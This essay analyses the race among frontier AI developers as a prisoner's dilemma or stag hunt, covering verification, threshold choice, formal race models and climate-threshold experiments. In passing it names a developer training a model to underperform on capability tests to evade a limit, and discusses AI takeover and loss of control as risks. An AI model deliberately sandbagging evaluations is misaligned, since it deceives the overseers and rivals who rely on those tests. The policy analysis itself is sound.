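# The prisoner's dilemma among AI developers, and whether a verifiable threshold could let rivals agree to stop

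## The dilemma and what an agreement would have to do

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many of their leaders think the technology is moving faster than anyone can make it safe, but say they cannot slow down alone because a rival who kept going would take the lead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A month earlier, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

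Journalists soon called this predicament a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One way out is an agreement with some means of catching cheats. For AI, the agreement would set a line, which is a stated level of some quantity or ability that the parties agree not to cross, or not to cross until they have met some condition. They could use the line to stop development or only to pace it, which means slowing the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic's chief executive wants pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting model training.

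### Who is racing, and what each fears losing

The American side consists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their clearest fear is commercial. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record stock market offerings, though OpenAI had ruled one out for 2026. A company about to sell shares on the strength of its growth has an obvious reason not to stop while its rivals continue.

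Developers may also fear falling behind for less mercenary reasons. Someone who believes their own company is the careful one will see its falling behind as a harm to the world as well as to the company. Zarkesh (2026), who had left Anthropic, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the case for staying ahead there was altruistic, and that the bar for any decision that risked the company's position seemed disturbingly high. This is one former employee's impression, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals, as probably all of them do, could reason the same way.

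The United States government fears losing its lead to China, where developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that American companies and policymakers expect a unilateral slowdown to give these competitors the lead. Chinese developers and their government presumably worry that a stop proposed by the leader would keep them in second place. They also have reason to question the leader's motives. Chinese academics noted in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a public offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause.

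### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story to help an audience of psychologists follow it. In a common version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves a year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years instead of one.

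In the AI version, the suspects are two developers, A and B, who must each decide whether to stop at some line or race past it. The table shows an invented payoff for each outcome, and higher numbers are better.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| **A races** | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B stops, A gets 6 by stopping and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 4 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 4, when each could have had 6 if both had stopped.

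Promises alone do not help. Suppose A and B both promise to stop. If A believes B, A expects to be in the left-hand column, where it gets 10 by racing and 6 by stopping. The more A trusts B's promise, the more certain A can be of gaining by breaking its own.

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth. The argument so far depends only on their order. A developer does best if it races alone, next best if both stop, worse if both race, and worst if it stops alone. Whether the real race has payoffs in this order is disputed. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter once someone can check whether a developer has stopped.

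### What checking changes

Suppose A and B do agree to stop, and A considers racing in secret. Let *d* be the probability that B finds out in time to respond, and suppose that B responds by racing as well. With probability 1 − *d* nobody notices, and A collects 10. With probability *d* both sides are back to racing, and A gets 4. On average, cheating pays

10(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 10 − 6*d*.

Keeping the agreement yields 6, so cheating has the lower expected value only if 10 − 6*d* is less than 6, which requires *d* to be greater than two thirds.

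The two-thirds figure depends on the payoffs. It is the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and from both stopping, divided by the difference between the payoffs from racing alone and from both racing. If the payoff from racing alone were 20 instead of 10, *d* would have to exceed seven eighths. If that payoff stayed at 10 but both sides came to dread an open race and valued it at 1 instead of 4, *d* would only have to exceed four ninths. Inspectors can therefore be less effective when the parties are more afraid of an open race.

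The condition "in time" matters because late detection deters less. American thinking about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, reflected the same idea. In the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the agency's deputy director told senators that verification should catch any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond, and that this ability would deter the Soviets from cheating. If A has built up a head start worth one point before B finds out, A gets 5 instead of 4, and *d* has to exceed four fifths to deter cheating. If the head start is worth two points, A gets 6 even when B always finds out, so no detection rate makes cheating worse for A than keeping the agreement.

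Inspectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose that with probability *f* B wrongly concludes that an honest A is cheating, and the agreement collapses. A's expected payoff from honesty is then 6 − 2*f*, and *d* has to exceed (2 + *f*)/3. With these payoffs, a 10% chance of a false alarm raises the minimum *d* only slightly, from 67% to 70%.

Good checking turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each side's best reply is to do what the other does. If *d* is 0.9, secretly racing against an honest partner averages 4.6, which is less than the 6 from cooperating. Staying honest against a secret racer averages 3.6, since the honest side usually notices and joins the race, and that is less than the 4 from racing at once. The stag hunt is named after a story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia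 of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the stag is worth 2 to each hunter, a hare is worth 1 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on trust, and better checking reduces how much trust the parties need. If *d* is 0.75, A should keep the agreement only if A thinks B is at least two thirds likely to keep it too. If *d* is 0.9, a 22% chance is enough.

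Nobody knows what *d* would be for AI. Anthropic was not optimistic, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a developer that secretly kept going during a pause might end up ahead, which is a strong reason to "defect quietly". But *d* does not have to be 1. The foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 study of arms control verification assumes that total certainty is unobtainable, so the useful question is how large an evasion would have to be to matter. It also warns that people who argue about verification are often really arguing about whether they want the agreement at all.

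### Why the line should be conspicuous

The calculation treats detection as yes-or-no. In a real dispute, A would see something suspicious, B would have an explanation, and A would have to decide whether the agreement was over. An agreement therefore needs a point at which a breach is unambiguous. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument about where to find such points when writing about limited war.

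Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that adversaries who both want to limit a conflict settle on a limit that stands out, such as a river, a national border or an even split. Each will stop only where it expects the other to stop, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way, so they need a point that both expect. Between such points, there is no reason to stop at one place rather than the next. A bargainer who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. The conspicuous point may have little to recommend it beyond the lack of any other obvious place to stop.

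Schelling's best example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other's armies in the Second World War, largely by tacit understanding. He considered other rules the two sides might have adopted, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for defence, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and some might have been fairer. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, which "no gas" avoids. He drew the same contrast for nuclear weapons. Their sizes and uses vary almost continuously, so no rule permitting some of them has an obvious stopping place. He concluded that workable limits must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous."

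Ease of detection was only part of his reason. Crossing a simple limit is a dramatic act, and both sides know they may not find another limit to stop at. That shared danger keeps them from crossing it. He thought a single use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might remove most of the inhibition against using them in the next one.

Schelling's argument may apply less strongly to AI, because he was mainly concerned with adversaries who cannot negotiate openly, whereas AI companies and governments can talk. He did extend the argument to open bargaining, since an even split is just as even when people can talk, but he allowed that obvious solutions then have a weaker pull. His evidence was also thin. He proposed a thought experiment in which people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize if all their answers match. He predicted that only the simple limits would be popular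 answers, but said himself that this could not prove which limits would last in a war. The historical record supports him better. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* he recalled President Eisenhower remarking in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets just as one would use a bullet, yet the convention against using them survived.

If Schelling is right, pacing, the kind of agreement developers prefer, is harder to hold than a ban on further training. "No further training" resembles "no gas", while pacing is a matter of degree, and almost everything measurable about an AI model varies smoothly. A model that took 1.1 times as much computing as the limit allows is hardly different from one that took 0.9 times as much. But Schelling granted that even a parallel of latitude, which is only a line on a map, can serve when nothing better is available. A round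 number in a signed treaty might serve too, particularly if inspectors can measure it and the parties do not have to guess each other's expectations.

### What a line could measure

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually written as a power of ten. It depends on how many chips are used, how fast they work and how long they run. For example, 20,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. The chips take up space and draw power, so outsiders can look for physical signs of them.

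Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token in text it was not trained on. A lower loss means better predictions. A pretrained model has broad knowledge but is still awkward to use for most purposes.

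Post-training turns that predictor into something that can reason through a problem, use tools and follow instructions. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two models with identical pretraining can have very different abilities after post-training, which is a problem for any limit that covers only pretraining.

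Capability tests measure what the finished model can do rather than the inputs used to build it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and checks whether its fixes work. The independent evaluator METR instead measures a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to figures Anthropic gave in June 2026, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for a leading model in March 2024 to 12 hours for a leading model two years later. Models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly perfect scores in two years, and METR reported that a later model was close to the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Developers who base an agreement on a test score should therefore expect to have to revise it.

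### Four questions for any proposed line

Besides choosing a threshold, the parties to a pause must settle when the pause begins, when it ends and who rules on disputes, as Anthropic pointed out. But those terms won't make up for a badly chosen threshold, and there are four questions to ask about each candidate.

1. Can the parties measure it? Two competent people who apply the same procedure to the same model should get the same answer. Training compute does fairly well here, provided the parties agree on which operations to count. "Dangerous capability" does badly until somebody specifies a test.
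2. Can a developer game it? A company might split one large training run into several smaller ones, or train a model to do badly on the test. More efficient methods can have a similar effect without any intent to cheat, because they get more ability out of the same amount of computing.
3. Does it track the danger? A limit can be precise and hard to evade and still have little to do with what makes a model hazardous. This question often pulls against the first, since the inputs to training are easier to count than the abilities that worry people.
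4. Can a rival check it? A developer's own measurement will not reassure a competitor who suspects it of cheating. The rival, or an auditor whom the rival trusts, needs evidence, and the developer will want to provide it without giving away trade secrets or the model itself. Amodei's proposal for companies is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with the kind of ongoing access that an employee has, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Between two governments that distrust each other, that sort of access is a great deal harder to arrange.

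## Formal models of an AI race

The payoffs given earlier for developers A and B leave out the risk of disaster, although people propose stopping because they think the technology might be dangerous. The worst outcome in those payoffs is to stop alone and come second. Several groups of researchers have built models of the race that include the danger. They disagree about whether the result is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, mostly because they differ on whether a developer would rather continue while its rivals stop or have everyone stop.

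### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

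A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The last variable, *µ*, sets how much capability matters. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, teams differ a lot in capability and skimping on safety gains them little, but when it is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

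Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose every team has the same safety level *s*, and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

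*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity lowers safety because it makes overtaking a rival more valuable. Extra teams lower it because each team has less to lose. A team that expects to win one race in five gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the fewest precautions, and a weak team can still win if all the others are weak too. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by taking even fewer precautions than the leader. It will not try if the leader's safety level is no higher than the margin divided by *e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level and takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

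The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the two-team rows, ignorant teams already take every precaution, so information can only lead some of them to take fewer. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can slightly lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and *µ* are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability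 than to know only their own.

The result about information is a problem for proposals to use inspectors, who might tell each side how close the other is to a breakthrough. But teams in this model cannot agree to stop, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Armstrong and colleagues suggested agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, and warned that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. Inspectors would avoid much of the problem if they reported whether a rival had kept to a limit but not how close it was to a breakthrough.

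The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so it can be used to study how dangerous a race gets once the teams are in it, but not whether to race.

### When racing is the dominant choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, at the same time as the other, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The model assumes that one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives *W* and the other receives *L* (*A* and *B* in the RAND paper's notation).

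If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI, its use to make weapons of mass destruction, or a great-power conflict.

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but it brings on the cost *c*. It therefore pays only if

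(0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, the country incurs *c* whatever it does. Accelerating too restores its even chance, so accelerating is the better reply regardless of *c*. If the inequality holds, accelerating is the dominant choice and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, each country's best reply is to match the other, which makes the game a stag hunt.

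For example, let *W* be 10, *L* be 2 and *x* be 0.25, which makes the left-hand side 2. With *c* at 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both accelerate, but a country that accelerates alone gets 7 and leaves its rival with 3. With *c* at 3, a country that accelerates alone gets only 5, less than the 6 it gets if both hold back.

Abraham and colleagues summarise their result as a comparison between the risks and the advantage of being first. Their formula makes the condition for cooperation easier to meet than that summary suggests, because *c* only has to outweigh the value of a country's improved odds of coming first, which is less than half the gap in payoff between first and second place. In the example, the gap is 8, and a *c* of 3 is enough to remove the temptation to race.

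The formula also implies that restraint becomes easier if the prize for being first shrinks, if governments think the danger is greater, or if rushing does little to improve a country's chances.

A second version of the model lets the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and gives them a payoff for ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can then threaten to accelerate in every later round if the other accelerates. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, and suppose that in a round without AGI, each country gets 2 if both hold back and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 3. The threat deters both countries only if the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below 50%, because the punishment can only happen in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues kept this chance fixed, but if it rises as the technology improves, an agreement that holds in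 the early years could fail as AGI gets close, when it matters most.

In every version, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore concluded that the United States and China would need both common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify each other's restraint.

They list many simplifications, and two matter a lot here. First, the model assumes the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already racing gains no safety by holding back. If a second racer added enough danger, holding back could be worthwhile even then. Second, the model assumes the countries agree about how large the risks and benefits are, which real governments may not. The model also leaves out sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, started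 from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome.

### The argument that the race is a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask what else would be true if the assumptions behind the usual argument for racing to superintelligence were true, without trying to estimate the danger. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all mental tasks. The assumptions are that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational and chiefly concerned with survival. According to the argument, such a state cannot let a rival build superintelligence first.

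Katzke and Futerman replied that if superintelligence is that powerful, racing to build it is extremely dangerous even for the leading state. A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader succeeded. The rival would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the leader had got, or thought it could win the race itself.

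The winner might also lose control of a system that can defeat any army. Such a system gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow too fast for other states to catch up, and that speed leaves very little time to work out how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

Katzke and Futerman concluded that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff is listed first, the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. They therefore think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

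The 11% figure depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would not race. If it got 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. So the argument works only if the three dangers would ruin even an uncontested victory, and they do not all seem strong enough. A state that cheated on an agreement would do so in secret, and a rival will not attack a project it has not noticed. Concentrated power is a danger to citizens, but the leaders who decide whether to race might end up holding that power. The remaining danger, loss of control, threatens a lone racer as much as anybody, though one with no pursuer would have more time to be careful.

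Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad. It will then build, but this decision depends on what it expects China to do.

The argument applies less well to companies. A developer hoping to sell shares can profit from being a year ahead even without a decisive military advantage, so it can gain by racing when its rivals do not.

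A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion from loss of control alone. Suppose that if nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, which counts as 0. Winning is worth *W*, and disaster is worth some negative amount *D*. If building it ends in disaster with probability *p*, a developer whose rival has stopped can expect (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD* from racing, which is less than 0 when

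*p* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

Above that level, a racer who takes the danger seriously is not tempted to defect, because it would be risking disaster when it could have safety without giving anything up. *p* has to exceed 50% if disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The post was partly an answer to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash worried that a country that held back could not retaliate once a rival had switched on a working superintelligence. According to the post, the cost of losing does not appear in the formula. A developer whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing, so it has no reason to break an agreement out of fear of losing.

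But fear of losing does raise how confident each side must be that its rival will stop. Suppose *W* is 1, *D* is −9 and *p* is 15%. If losing is worth −1, a side should stop when it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to stop. If losing is worth −5, that threshold rises to 84%. So the post is right that Ash's worry does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but two rivals who fear losing could still easily end up racing.

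### Whose estimate of the danger counts

A developer decides whether to build based on the risk it perceives, whatever the true risk is. The essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* defends the prisoner's dilemma on these grounds, arguing that the people choosing whether to build only have to believe the payoffs. Someone who is confident of racing safely will be tempted to race even if that confidence is misplaced. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, agree that decisions follow perceptions but are more hopeful, because they see expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI.

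Rivals would race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also race in a stag hunt if neither trusted the other, so watching AI developers can't settle whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguished between people racing and people having good selfish reasons to race. She compared AI developers to cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

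Company leaders' statements are a little more informative. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. At about 10%, the temptation to race disappears for someone who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. But these statements may exaggerate, since a developer that wanted its rivals to stop would have reason to sound worried. People also disagree about the value of winning. A commenter on the post noted that an individual leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

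One unworried party can be enough to start a race. Suppose A thinks a race would probably end in disaster, B thinks it would be safe, and each knows what the other thinks. B will race even if it expects A to stop. A knows this, and its best response to a rival that races is to race too, so both race. In this case it is enough for B to believe it can race and win, whereas *Why AGI is not like climate change* describes the prisoner's dilemma as lasting while both sides believe they can.

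Other states may be able to deal with a sceptic without persuading it. The online essay *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* imagines a country whose leader does not see the danger, surrounded by an alliance of powers that do. The alliance could intervene to change that country's incentives. This might work on a small state, but it is much harder to see who could do it to the United States or China.

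Unequal abilities can have a similar effect to unequal beliefs. Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they based on expert surveys. When the states are nearly level, both race if they fear catastrophe too little, and both pause if they fear it enough. At intermediate levels of fear, the game is a stag hunt. In another case, which they call subversion, a state with a comfortable lead pauses because it has a lot to lose, while the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

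### Putting the risk into the payoff table

A belief that racing is dangerous can change the expected payoffs in the table for A and B. Suppose any race, whether by one developer or both, ends in disaster with probability *p*, and disaster is worth 0 to each. If both stop, each still gets 6. If both race, each now gets 4(1 − *p*) on average. If only one races, it gets 10(1 − *p*) on average and the other still gets 0.

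If B stops, A does better by racing when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 6, which means *p* is below 0.4. Above 0.4, A does better by stopping too. But if B races, A gets 4(1 − *p*) by racing and nothing by stopping, so A does better by racing unless disaster is certain. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt once *p* passes 0.4, even without inspections.

Inspectors can help below 0.4. A developer that races in secret and gets caught with probability *d* can expect (1 − *p*)(10 − 6*d*), and this has to be less than the 6 it would get from keeping the agreement. Solving for *d* gives

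*d* > 5/3 − 1/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of disaster, *p* | Racing alone pays | Racing together pays each | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.6 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 0% |

At *p* = 0.25, the inspectors need to catch only one cheat in three instead of two in three. These figures assume that disaster is no worse than being left behind. If disaster were worth −10 instead of 0, the temptation would disappear at *p* = 0.2.

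Fear of disaster also reduces the need for trust. With no inspectors and *p* at 0.5, A should stop if it thinks B is at least two thirds likely to stop. At *p* = 0.75, a 22% chance is enough. When the table left disaster out, detection rates of 75% and 90% produced the same two thresholds, respectively. A shared belief in the danger and good verification can therefore partly substitute for each other.

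A shared estimate of *p* matters because inspections have to deter whichever side is less worried. If A believes *p* is 0.4 and B believes it is 0, B will cheat unless the detection rate is above 67%, however worried A is. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes that an audit catches a cheat 80% of the time. That rate would deter even B, provided the auditors actually visited, but nobody has measured it.

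### Hidden progress and growing computing power

In two models from late 2026, developers respond to each other over time, and the speed of detection matters in both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing here means advancing no faster than safety research does.

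When the risk from getting ahead is low, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing because racing together is worth more to both of them, so there is no dilemma for an agreement to solve. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the danger is not. In between, either can happen, and a firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by going first. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows down gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing.

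Those results assume that each firm can see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. As in the table, greater danger can make up for slower detection, though racing together is also an equilibrium at every delay. The model makes the favorable assumption that both firms always know exactly where the danger begins.

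An agreement can also become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause their AI research but keep adding computing power. The more chips a country has, the faster it can advance if it secretly restarts its research. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it restarted at the start of the agreement, but less than six months if it restarted two years later. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to notice and respond, so both sides have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than they gain by cooperating.

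With Gan's illustrative numbers, the countries could sustain a pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months, while doubling the cost would make the pause unsustainable from the start.

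## Laboratory experiments on known and unknown danger lines

Real developers, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, do not know where the danger begins. Experiments with human players suggest that this ignorance alone could break an agreement. Economists and psychologists designed the experiments with climate change in mind, because warming past some tipping point might cause an abrupt catastrophe such as the loss of the polar ice sheets.

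### Why an unknown line brings the dilemma back

The theory behind the experiments comes from economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). Cutting emissions is normally a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. Barrett added a tipping point that leads to a catastrophe for every country if their combined cuts are too small. If countries know where the tipping point is and the loss is large enough, each will want to do its share when the others do, since falling even slightly short would bring on the catastrophe. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country can prevent the catastrophe alone. The countries therefore face a coordination problem, as in a stag hunt, and a treaty can solve it by establishing what each can expect from the others.

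If nobody knows where the tipping point is, a country that cuts its emissions slightly less keeps all the money it saves and makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. Barrett found that this usually turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, as long as the average loss is large enough. Barrett's example of a known threshold with unknown consequences is the Y2K computer bug, because everyone knew the date it would strike.

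Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg later turned the theory into a game for ten players. Each player can put up to 20 chips into a common pool, ten that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every player receives €0.05 for each chip in the pool, but loses €15 if the pool falls short of a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone gives 15. A player who holds back one chip saves €1, but loses €0.05 and sets off the €15 loss. A player who trusts the others to give their share therefore has no reason to hold back.

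Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and everyone gives 20 chips to be safe. Holding back one chip still saves €1, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. With the lost €0.05, the total loss is €0.20, so the player comes out €0.80 ahead. The same is true of every expensive chip, for every player. Once everyone holds back their expensive chips, the pool has at most 100 chips, too few to reduce the risk, so the cheap chips are not worth giving either. Each player starts with €11 and ends with −€4, but would have ended with €10 if everyone had given 20 chips.

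### What the players did

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested four versions of the game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten in each version. Besides the €11, each student had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up losing their own money. The instructions did not mention the climate.

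After five practice rounds in changing groups, the students played once for real. Each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution. The proposals and pledges were not binding, but everyone saw them before simultaneously choosing how much to give. If the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set its value at the end.

With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. All ten avoided it when the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups avoided it, whether the loss was fixed or uncertain. Only four of the 20 gave enough to have any chance. The best chance was 20%, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

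The success of the groups that did not know the size of the loss offers limited reassurance. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose partners all give their share saves a net €5.25 by giving nothing, so even the smallest possible loss, €10, was enough to deter cheating. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when some players doubt that there will be any catastrophe, as is common in disagreements about AI.

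When the students knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. Those who didn't know it proposed a higher group total on average (166 chips instead of 152) and pledged slightly more, but 82% of them broke their pledges, and their groups gave an average of only 77 chips instead of 151. Questionnaire answers suggest that the students made proposals mainly to get others to contribute.

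A known threshold did not guarantee success. Each of the two groups that missed the threshold of 150 failed because one student gave far less than promised. Barrett also describes an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six knew they had to collect €120 but could not communicate. Only five of the ten groups succeeded, and Barrett attributed the failures to the lack of communication.

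The students who faced an unknown threshold also gave more than the theory predicts. Purely self-interested players would have given nothing, but these students most often gave ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

### Narrowing the uncertainty

If uncertainty is the problem, reducing it should help, and the payoffs imply how much reduction is necessary. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, holding back one chip adds 1/*R* to the chance of losing €15. With the lost €0.05, this outweighs the €1 saved only if

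15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means *R* can be no more than about 15.8 chips.

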